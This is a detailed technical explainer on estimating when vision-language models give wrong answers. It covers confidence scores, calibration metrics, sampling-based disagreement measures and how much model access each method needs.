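# Estimating when a vision-language model is wrong without access to its internals

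## What is being estimated, and how much of the model can be seen?

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text together. Given a photograph, it can pick a label from a list, write a caption, or answer a question in ordinary words. VLMs make mistakes at all three tasks, and their wrong answers are usually as well formatted and fluent as their right ones.

Uncertainty estimation gives each answer an uncertainty score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Software can then withhold answers with high scores, pass them to a person, or send the question to a stronger model. Failure prediction is the task of ranking or classifying a model's answers by whether they are wrong. It concerns individual answers, whereas an overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the answer about a particular X-ray or road sign is among the 10% that are wrong.

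The methods a user can apply depend on the form of the model's output and how much of the model's computation the user can see.

### Two kinds of model

A contrastive VLM turns images and texts into vectors (embeddings) in one shared space. It then picks the candidate text whose embedding is closest to the image's. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step adjusted the model on a batch of 32,768 pairs, to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) within each true pair and lower it for every mismatched pair in the batch.

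After this training, CLIP can sort images into classes for which it never had labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP embeds the sentences and the image, then picks the class whose sentence embedding is nearest to the image embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

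Behind the winning label stands a full set of probabilities. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities between the image and the candidate texts, the probability of candidate j is

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

This function is the softmax. The temperature τ, which CLIP learns in training, controls how strongly small differences in similarity turn into large differences in probability. The simplest uncertainty score takes the highest of these probabilities and subtracts it from one:

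u = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ

Its name, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), comes from *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022). They built it for a related task, out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising images that belong to none of the listed classes. CLIP always picks a class from the list, so it will label a photograph of a tree as a bird if no other listed class is closer. Ming and colleagues took a high top probability as a sign that the image belongs to a listed class. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) uses the one-minus form above as a baseline for predicting errors.

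The two versions also differ greatly in temperature. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one of 1,000 class sentences and 0.20 to each of the other 999. CLIP's training allows a temperature as low as 0.01, which would give the top class a probability of 0.96 and the image an MCM score of 0.04. Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which would give the same top class a probability of 0.0011 and the image an MCM score of 0.999. An MCM score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

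A generative VLM answers a question about an image in free text. One example is Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Given a street scene and a question about how many people are waiting at the crossing, it builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is.

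There is no list of candidate answers, so MCM has no direct counterpart. "Three" and "There are three people" are the same answer, but the model's probability is divided among these and every other wording. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) objects to scores built from token probabilities for this reason, because they mix up confidence in a string of words with confidence in the answer it expresses.

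### Unclear inputs and gaps in the model

An answer can be uncertain because the input does not settle it, as when the photograph is blurred, the object is half out of frame, or the question has two readings. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and a better model would not remove it. Text can be as unclear as an image. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone fits both. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but a text encoder that sees only the word could just as well place it near athletes. Adding "a type of pet" to the sentence helped by making the description more specific.

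Epistemic uncertainty arises when the input contains the answer but the model lacks the knowledge to extract it. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at counting objects, reading German traffic signs and classifying satellite images. People can do all three without special training, so the images must contain enough information.

The distinction affects what to do next, since a sharper photograph helps when the image is unclear and a stronger model helps when the model lacks knowledge. It matters less for failure prediction, which only estimates whether the answer is wrong. MCM cannot separate the two causes, because a flat set of probabilities can come from a blurred photograph of a dog or from a breed that CLIP never learned to recognise. A model's ignorance also may not produce flat probabilities. Lafon and colleagues show an American Eskimo dog that a VLM labelled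 a Siberian husky with a high top probability, so MCM did not flag the error.

### What the user can see

The levels of access run roughly from least to most:

| The user receives | Scores that become possible |
|---|---|
| One answer in words | A confidence that the model states along with its answer; a separately trained error predictor that reads the question, image and answer |
| Several answers to the same question | Disagreement among the answers |
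| Token probabilities | Entropy or likelihood of the answer's tokens; the probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer |
| Final embeddings of image and texts | MCM and other scores from the similarities; an error predictor trained on embeddings |
| Hidden states and attention | Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's intermediate values |
| Weights | Fine-tuning the model to signal its own errors; running it repeatedly with parts of the network switched off |

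The first two rows are text-only access, since querying the model again returns only more text. Token probabilities and final embeddings are output-level access, and the last two rows are white-box access. The rows are not strictly ordered by access, because token probabilities come from generative models and final embeddings, in the sense used here, come from contrastive ones. A user therefore rarely has to choose between the two. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of one, can use a score from any access level, so it has no row of its own.

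Some methods can be used at either of two levels of access. Asking a model whether its own answer is true requires only text access if the user keeps just the word it returns. However, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual version reads the probability of the word "true", so it needs output-level access and a second pass through the model. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Seifi and colleagues weight the groups by token probabilities, but if a provider hides those, counting the answers in each group is enough, so the method can work with text alone. Drawing ten samples in addition to the answer takes eleven times as much computation as producing the answer alone.

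The term "black-box" doesn't reliably indicate how much access a method needs. Lafon and colleagues apply it to ViLU, an error predictor that never touches the VLM's weights but does need the image and text embeddings, which no chatbot interface returns with its answers. Hayes and colleagues use the term much more strictly. Their error predictor, Pinocchio, needs only the question, the image if there is one, and the answer, and they classify methods that use token probabilities as white-box. A user with only a chat window could therefore run Pinocchio but not ViLU.

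### What commercial providers return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see everything listed in the table. Users of commercial models can see less, and access has been shrinking at the two companies with the clearest record.

Access to token probabilities in OpenAI's GPT-6 models depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameters for log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) and temperature unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the family, do not. Token probabilities are therefore unavailable for the models people would most want to check. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, they are available only for answers given without reasoning,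 and they are of little use for judging the answer the same model would have reached with reasoning.

Losing the temperature setting also limits repeated sampling. A user can still ask GPT-6 Astra the same question ten times, but cannot raise the temperature to get more varied answers.

Google at first expanded access instead. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, and declared that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Developers later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked the day before now returned an error. On the same forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply was that the interface was working as intended and that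 the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

It is less clear whether the older Gemini models return log-probabilities. J_Kvt still had them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a developer in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. Google Cloud's reference documentation lists a field for an answer's average log-probability, but that doesn't prove that a given model returns a value for it.

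For Anthropic's Claude, there is only a general remark by Hayes and colleagues, who list it with GPT-5 and Gemini as closed models that expose little of the internal signal that might warn of an error. Seifi and colleagues write that token-level methods do not apply to closed-source models at all. That is slightly too strong given GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but it is a sound working assumption about the most capable commercial models in late 2026.

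### Putting errors in order

A score can be used to rank wrong answers above right ones, to give a calibrated probability of error, or to keep the error rate below a promised limit. A score that does one of these well may not do the others well, and each is evaluated with its own metrics.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 with 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

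Lafon and colleagues measured MCM in this way on CLIP's zero-shot labels for 13 image datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.818, ranging from 0.641 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, to 0.899 on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects and animals. They attribute the low values to CLIP's low accuracy, which was 35.8% on EuroSAT. Low accuracy cannot fully explain them, since MCM still reached 0.757 on a dataset of aircraft types where CLIP was right only 18.1% of the time.

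The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR95 uses only one. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the positive class, and lower is better. The same scores can give different FPR95 values depending on which class is positive. In the example, if wrong answers are the positive class, catching 95% of the two means catching both. The threshold must then drop to 0.4, which falsely flags one of the three right answers, so FPR95 is 33%. If right answers are the positive class, keeping all three means accepting scores up to 0.5, which also accepts one of the two wrong answers, so FPR95 is 50%.

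In their work on out-of-distribution detection, Ming and colleagues treat images from the listed classes as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images wrongly accepted as belonging to those classes. For error detection on the 13 datasets, Lafon and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 70.6% for MCM. If errors are the positive class there, as they are in ViLU's training labels, then catching 95% of CLIP's mistakes with MCM means also flagging about 70% of its correct answers, which sounds much worse than an AUROC above 0.8.

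A more practical measure comes from selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the score is below a threshold. The answer rate at a fixed risk is the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, within a chosen limit. Seifi and colleagues use a limit of 20%. In the five-answer example, the two answers with the lowest scores are both right. Adding the third brings in a mistake and raises the risk to 33%, and adding the fourth lowers it only to 25%, so the answer rate at 20% risk is 40%. A perfect ranking would put the three right answers first and raise the rate to 60%.

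Unlike the AUROC, this measure depends on the model's accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy can answer everything at 20% risk even if its score is useless. The twelve generative VLMs that Seifi and colleagues tested were right 61% of the time on average. At that accuracy, a model with a perfect ranking could answer about 76% of questions at 20% risk (0.61 divided by 0.8), but the best single method reached only 46%.

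### Probabilities one can take at face value

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all five scores in the example gives 0.81 and 0.16 for the wrong answers and 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 for the right ones. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But squaring would mislead a user who reads the scores as probabilities of error. The original scores average 0.42, close to the 40% of answers that were wrong, while the squared scores average only 0.25 and make the model look much more reliable than it is.

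Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the answers with a stated 30% chance of error should be wrong. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), answers are grouped into bins by stated probability. The ECE is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. With all five answers in a single bin, squaring raises the ECE from 0.02 to about 0.15. Real evaluations use more answers and more bins; Hayes and colleagues use 15 bins.

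The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of error and the outcome, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the example, squaring the scores raises it from 0.134 to 0.161. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE, but a low ECE is easy to achieve. If all five answers get the same score of 0.4, the ECE is exactly zero while the AUROC is 0.5, because the probabilities are right on average but useless for choosing among the answers. The Brier score is worse in this case, at 0.24.

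The same split shows up in real data. Hayes and colleagues used Platt scaling to correct the confidence that models stated about their own answers. This method fits a smooth rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on labelled examples. The ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610 because a rising curve doesn't change how the answers are ranked. A paper could report the drop in ECE as a near-complete repair, even though the correction wouldn't help a user pick out the wrong answers.

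By contrast, temperature scaling, a common correction for classifiers, can change which of two images gets the higher score when there are more than two classes. This is because it changes the temperature inside the softmax, before the highest probability is taken. In tests by Lafon and colleagues, temperature scaling raised MCM's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.904 on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and lowered it from 0.641 to 0.630 on EuroSAT.

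MCM at a temperature of 1 shows how much the two aims can differ. With 1,000 classes, nearly every score is just below one, which would be absurd as a probability of error. Yet on ImageNet, Ming and colleagues used such scores to distinguish images of the listed classes from images of other classes, with an average AUROC of 0.915. Entropy, which measures disagreement among answers, is not a probability either. Seifi and colleagues convert each method's scores into error probabilities on a calibration set (labelled examples kept apart from training) before computing the ECE and Brier score.

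### Keeping errors below a limit

Good ranking or calibration on past data does not guarantee anything about future answers. Neither does the answer rate at 20% risk, because it is calculated using whichever threshold works best on the answers being scored. In deployment, the threshold has to be chosen beforehand. Seifi and colleagues simulate this in a further test by fixing one threshold per model and method, using up to 60 labelled examples from each benchmark, and applying it unchanged everywhere. This test is fairer, but it still does not guarantee how a system will perform on new answers.

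Conformal prediction is the method that aims to guarantee a maximum error rate, which the user chooses in advance. It returns sets of answers that miss the right one no more often than that rate on average. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds even when the underlying score ranks errors poorly, though the sets are then larger.

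## Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

The simplest way to get an uncertainty score is to ask the model how sure it is. This requires only the model's text output and almost no extra computation. However, VLMs state high confidence for most of their answers, including the wrong ones. Training can make stated confidence match accuracy considerably better, but it requires access to the weights, which users of closed commercial models don't have.

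### Ways of asking

Most studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, added "please rate your confidence in your answer between 0 and 100%" to questions about photographs. When asked how many octopuses were in a photo of five, GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, replied "1 octopus (confidence 100%)". The uncertainty score is 100% minus the stated confidence, so it is zero for this wrong answer.

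A user can also allow the model not to answer. Seifi and colleagues add the instruction "if you cannot answer confidently, return 'unknown' as the answer". When asked about a shop sign too blurred to read, the model might reply only "unknown". The resulting score has just two values, abstained or answered.

For multiple-choice questions, the user can ask the model for a probability for every option. A prompt might read, "For each option, give the probability that it is correct, in JSON format", and a possible reply is {"A": 0.70, "B": 0.15, "C": 0.10, "D": 0.05}. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version for open questions, in which the model proposes its own candidate answers, adds "none of the above", and divides a total probability of 1 among them. An older version doesn't require the confidences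 to sum to 1, and the paper's sample output for it gives three answers confidences of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20, which total 1.2.

Models also express doubt in phrases such as "I am not very sure", which software must convert to a number before it can rank answers. The format may affect how much doubt a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) compared hedging phrases, abstention and numerical scores in Qwen3-4B, a small text-only model. Overconfidence was greatest with numerical scores, which are also the easiest format to use. This is weak evidence about VLMs because the experiment covered only one model, which cannot process images.

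### Overconfidence

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision on 39 privately taken photographs from Japan. They chose hard questions, such as how many lanterns were floating on a river. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time and stated a mean confidence of 62.6%. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time and stated a mean confidence of 88.4%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4V and 38.4 for Gemini Pro Vision. Both values match the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which happens only if no confidence bin is underconfident.

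Refusing to answer improved GPT-4V's calibration results. When shown an image of a large flock of birds, it declined to count them and stated 0% confidence, which the researchers treat as perfect calibration. Gemini Pro Vision estimated 100 birds in the same image, with 80% confidence.

Thirty-nine images are very few, and both models are long out of date, but later work found the same tendency. Seifi and colleagues cite three 2025 studies, by Xuan and colleagues, Borszukovszki and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, as evidence that VLMs are overconfident and poorly calibrated when they state their confidence as a number. In its review of earlier work, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that ECE rose with the severity of image corruption and that the models remained overconfident throughout. Du and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Yang,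 Han and colleagues (2026) in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that VLM confidence is insensitive to degraded images. This probably explains the rise in ECE, since the gap between confidence and accuracy grows when accuracy falls and confidence does not.

Seifi and colleagues tested twelve open-weight VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen3-VL. Of the confidence statements that software could read, 80.7% were at the maximum. Overall, 9.6% of replies didn't follow the requested format, ranging from 2.7% to 25.9% by model. Both problems persisted in larger models.

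With so many identical scores, stated confidence can't rank the answers well. Suppose 61 of 100 answers are right, matching the study's average accuracy, and 81 of the 100 have a stated confidence of 100%. In the best case, the 19 answers with lower confidence are all wrong. The other 20 wrong answers are then tied with all 61 right ones. Ties count half, so the AUROC is (19 + 10)/39, or 0.74. The measured average AUROC was only 0.60.

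These results come from open-weight models, so they don't establish how overconfident GPT-6 Astra or other leading commercial models are.

### Permission to answer "unknown"

Prompted abstention also had an average AUROC of 0.60 in the tests by Seifi and colleagues. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates at which it flags wrong and right answers. So on average, the models abstained 20 percentage points more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

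How often a model abstains depends heavily on the kind of answer requested. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions about images, the models abstained 16.8% of the time when prompted for only a final answer and 3.3% of the time when prompted for a detailed one. Their accuracy was nearly the same (55.4% and 54.6%), so they had about as many errors to flag in both cases. On MMMU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, they were right 45.8% of the time but abstained on 6.2% of questions. Seifi and colleagues suggest that a list of options pushes models to choose one.

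Unlike numerical confidence, abstention improves in newer and larger models. With one threshold fixed in advance, it sorted the answers of Qwen2-VL-72B into right and wrong with 75.1% accuracy, and those of Qwen3-VL-8B with 73.2%. No other method did better on either model. Its accuracy averaged 66.3% across all twelve models, compared with about 61% for accepting every answer. Abstention therefore catches some errors, but a model's failure to abstain is not a reliable sign that its answer is right.

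### What recalibration can repair

If answers with a stated confidence of 100% are right 70% of the time on a calibration set, a user can read "100%" as "70%". Recalibration does this across the whole range of stated confidence. It can correct overconfidence without access to the model, provided new questions resemble those in the calibration set.

Seifi and colleagues recalibrated confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.29 before the correction, and every method they recalibrated had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13 afterwards. Assigning the average error rate to every answer did just as well, so the low ECE doesn't mean that the scores had become informative.

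A strictly rising correction, such as the Platt scaling that Hayes and colleagues used, keeps the answers in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. A step function can change it slightly, because scores on the same step become tied, and a tied pair counts as half whether its original order was right or wrong. Neither correction reverses the order of any pair or separates answers that all had a confidence of 100%. Separating those answers requires other information, such as the type of question, or a model that states its confidence differently.

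### Training models to state better confidence

*VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a training method that asks for two confidences. The model describes what it sees, reasons towards an answer, and rates the description and the reasoning separately. If v is the visual confidence and r the reasoning confidence, both between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

c = 2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the result is 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6, so doubt about one step lowers the result heavily. The method trains the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that includes a Brier-type score for the visual confidence.

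Yang and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Qwen3-VL, using ten benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.764 and the ECE fell from 0.432 to 0.116. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.768 and the ECE fell from 0.402 to 0.081. Training thus improved both the ranking and the probabilities, and recalibration alone could not have improved both.

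The size of the improvement is less certain. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained 8B model an average AUROC of 0.664 over ten benchmarks, which would cut the gain from about 0.21 to 0.10. Most of the benchmarks also consist of mathematical problems. On A-OKVQA, where the questions require general knowledge, the 8B model's AUROC rose only from 0.642 to 0.691, and its ECE stayed at about 0.06.

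Yang and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it. They replaced one part of the written response with a different version and measured how much the distribution of confidence scores changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), and treated values up to 0.1 as similar. When they replaced the description of the image, the untrained 4B model's confidence stayed similar in about 40% of cases, compared with 82% to 90% after training.

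Hiding the reasoning altogether gave a similar result. The average confidence of the untrained models fell by 0.043 (4B) and 0.079 (8B) on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of the trained models rose by 0.012 and 0.018. Confidence also did not reliably drop after the models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The trained 4B model used at least one such phrase in 57.2% of its responses.

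A model that learns which kinds of question it usually gets wrong can get better at ranking its answers by confidence without checking them. Yang and colleagues favour this explanation, although their experiments show only that confidence depends little on the reasoning and don't identify what it does depend on. If they are right, the trained confidence could help software decide which questions to send to a person, but it would be much less useful for catching a mistake on an easy question.

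### Stated likelihoods in place of token probabilities

Some methods need a probability for every answer option, which many commercial providers don't return. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) asked models to write these probabilities as JSON and used them for conformal prediction. To check them, they compared GPT-4o-mini's stated probabilities with its true token probabilities, which OpenAI did provide. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rank orders agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

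| Dataset | Questions | Mean true probability | Mean stated likelihood | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 112 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 65 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 36 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 119 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 120 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
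| Average | 90.4 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Azad and colleagues call the alignment "moderate-to-strong" and cite the highest correlations, 0.47 and 0.71. Both come from MMMU, which has the fewest questions, only 36. A rough 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.47 runs from 0.17 to 0.69. The average Pearson correlation is 0.29, which is weak, since a straight line would account for about 8% of the variation. On MMMU-Pro there was almost no relation. The comparison also omits the study's medical benchmark, where errors could do the most harm.

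Stated likelihoods are therefore a poor substitute for token probabilities, but they aren't necessarily worse at revealing errors. On ScienceQA, GPT-4o-mini's mean token probability was 0.95 and its mean stated likelihood 0.72, while its accuracy on the full benchmark was 71.5%. On MMMU-Pro, the corresponding figures were 0.71, 0.48 and 26.0%. The stated likelihoods were closer to the accuracy on both benchmarks, though still much too high on MMMU-Pro. Comparing how well the two scores separate errors from correct answers would require the AUROC of each, which Azad and colleagues do not report.

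The study then used stated likelihoods for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the grounds that neither Google nor Anthropic exposes token probabilities. That claim may be too strong for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since at least one developer obtained log-probabilities from it. For Claude and the newer Gemini models, outsiders have no token probabilities to compare with the stated likelihoods. The GPT-4o-mini result is not a reliable substitute, because the correlation between the two varied from almost zero to moderate within that one model, and another company's model may state likelihoods differently.

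The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.73 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on all six benchmarks and 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini on all six, without explaining why the values repeat. Elsewhere, it gives GPT-4o-mini accuracies ranging from 24.4% to 71.5% on the same benchmarks. The repeated values may be pooled averages or a reporting error, but they can't be separate measurements for each benchmark.

Even without token probabilities, a user of Claude or Gemini can compare the model's stated likelihoods with the correct answers on a labelled sample of their own questions. This tests whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones.

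## Does disagreement among a model's answers reveal its errors?

A model that states 100% confidence in a wrong answer may still give a different answer when asked again. Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and use the disagreement among its answers as an uncertainty score. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, sampling methods had average AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.74, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence. The sampling methods took 6 to 11 times as much computation as a single answer, and they don't detect a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

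### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how to calculate semantic entropy: draw N answers to the same question, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups.

The grouping relies on an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers mean the same if each follows from the other. "Three people are waiting" and "There are three people waiting" pass this test. "A golden retriever" and "a dog" fail it, because a dog needn't be a golden retriever. The software takes the answers one at a time, adding each to an existing group if it passes the test with a member of that group and starting a new group otherwise.

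In the frequency version, which needs only text, the probability pₖ of group k is the share of the N answers that fall into it. The semantic entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a user asks how many people are waiting at a crossing and samples ten answers from the model. Six mean "three", three mean "four" and one means "two". The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give zero, the lowest possible uncertainty score, even if all ten are "three" and five people are waiting.

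The entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. Wang and Zhang point out that the answer the user sees often comes from a separate run at low temperature. If that answer were "two", the entropy would still be 0.90, even though nine of the ten samples contradict it. A simple alternative is the share of samples that disagree with the answer the user sees, which would be 0.9 for "two" and 0.4 for "three".

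Another version weights the answers by their probability. In the form given by *Semantic Energy* (2025), an answer's weight is the product of its token probabilities divided by the sum of those products over all sampled answers. A group's share is the sum of its answers' weights. Suppose a model gives "three" with probability 0.30, "there are three" with 0.05 and "four" with 0.05. Counting answers gives the "three" group a share of 0.67 and the "four" group 0.33, with an entropy of 0.64. Weighting changes the shares to 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy to 0.38. Because Seifi and colleagues used such weights, their results for semantic entropy may differ from those a user with text-only access would get.

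### Similarity in place of groups

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different, so "a dog" and "a golden retriever" count as different, just as "a dog" and "a bus" do. Three other scores account for how similar the answers are.

Lexical similarity is the average overlap in wording between pairs of sampled answers, and low overlap signals uncertainty. It needs no entailment model, but wording is a rough guide to meaning. "He is holding a bat" and "He is holding a hat" overlap almost completely, while "two" and "a pair" don't overlap at all.

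The degree score, or DegMat, treats the answers as points in a graph and connects each pair with a weight wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, class it with lexical similarity as a black-box measure of how diverse the answers are. The weights can come from an entailment model, by averaging its probabilities in the two directions, or from the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. An answer's degree is the sum of its weights to all N answers, including itself. The uncertainty is one minus the average weight:

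U = 1 − (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ

With weights of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the ten answers about the crossing have 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 matching pairs out of 100, so U is 0.54. Each answer's degree also serves as its individual score, which is 6 for each "three" and 1 for the lone "two".

Kernel language entropy (KLE) also starts from a graph of similarities. It turns the graph into a matrix (a kernel), scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1, and computes −Σ λ ln λ over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. If the matrix records only which answers share a group, the eigenvalues for the crossing example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result is again 0.90 nats. Graded similarities give a different result. For example, if the only two answers are "a dog" and "a golden retriever", semantic entropy puts them in separate groups and gives 0.69 nats. If the kernel gives them a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues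 are 0.75 and 0.25, and KLE gives 0.56 nats.

Seifi and colleagues computed KLE and semantic entropy from the same ten samples, so differences in sampling can't explain why KLE had a higher average AUROC (0.74, compared with 0.71). They attribute the gain to free-form questions, on which the ten answers typically fall into five or six groups. Most of these questions therefore have similar semantic entropy, but the similarities between groups, which KLE uses, still vary. KLE also uses no token probabilities, so a user with text-only access could reproduce this result.

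### Rephrasing the question

A model may also give the same answer ten times to one wording and a different answer to another wording. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, use this as a sign of error. Their method has four steps:

1. The VLM answers the original question.
2. A small question generator receives the image and this answer, and writes a question that the answer would fit.
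3. The VLM answers the new question.
4. After up to five such questions, the share of answers that match the original one is the consistency score.

This takes up to six calls to the VLM. The generator doesn't receive the original question, so its questions are often not true rephrasings. Given a surfing photo and the answer "water", for example, it produced "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?"

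Khan and Fu tested the method on ALBEF and BLIP, with about 200 million parameters each, and on the 11-billion-parameter BLIP-2. They used three datasets: VQAv2, which resembles the models' training data; OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge; and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make models fail. BLIP's accuracy rose with consistency on all three, though the relation was weakest on AdVQA.

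The improvement in selective prediction is smaller than it looks. At 20% risk on OK-VQA, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions and 44% of those with five matching answers. But only about 40% of questions had five matching answers, so the consistency check left BLIP able to answer about 18% of all questions, fewer than without it. Khan and Fu also ranked questions with the same number of matches by the model's own confidence, which requires output-level access. On AdVQA, requiring five matches hardly helped at 40% risk (53% of questions with five matches, compared with 51% of all questions) and hurt at 30% risk (4%, compared with 9%).

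The method did less well in a later test on a different model. In *FUSE*, Zhang and Carlone (2026) reran it on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open-weight VLM from 2023. The method's AUROC was 0.761 on VQAv2 and 0.660 on AdVQA, but 0.512 on OK-VQA, which is barely above chance. Semantic entropy reached 0.840, 0.757 and 0.712 on the same datasets.

### Perturbing the image and question together

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) changes both the image and the question in ways that should preserve the right answer. It blurs the image at five strengths and has a small language model rephrase the question at five temperatures, from nearly unchanged to freely reworded. It then pairs them in order, from the lightest blur with the mildest rephrasing to the heaviest blur with the freest. The VLM answers all five pairs, another language model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups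 is the uncertainty score. Including the original answer, the method calls the VLM six times.

Zhang and colleagues flagged an answer as wrong when its entropy exceeded 1 and measured how often this verdict was correct. Across ten VLMs, VL-Uncertainty beat plain semantic entropy by an average of 6.5 percentage points on MM-Vet and 9.7 on LLaVA-Bench, which have open-ended questions. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 4.3 points on MMMU and 2.6 on ScienceQA.

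The fixed threshold can't work on questions with two options. Five answers split between two groups have an entropy of at most 0.67 nats (0.97 bits), which is below the threshold in either unit, so the method never flags these questions. Its detection accuracy on them therefore equals the VLM's accuracy.

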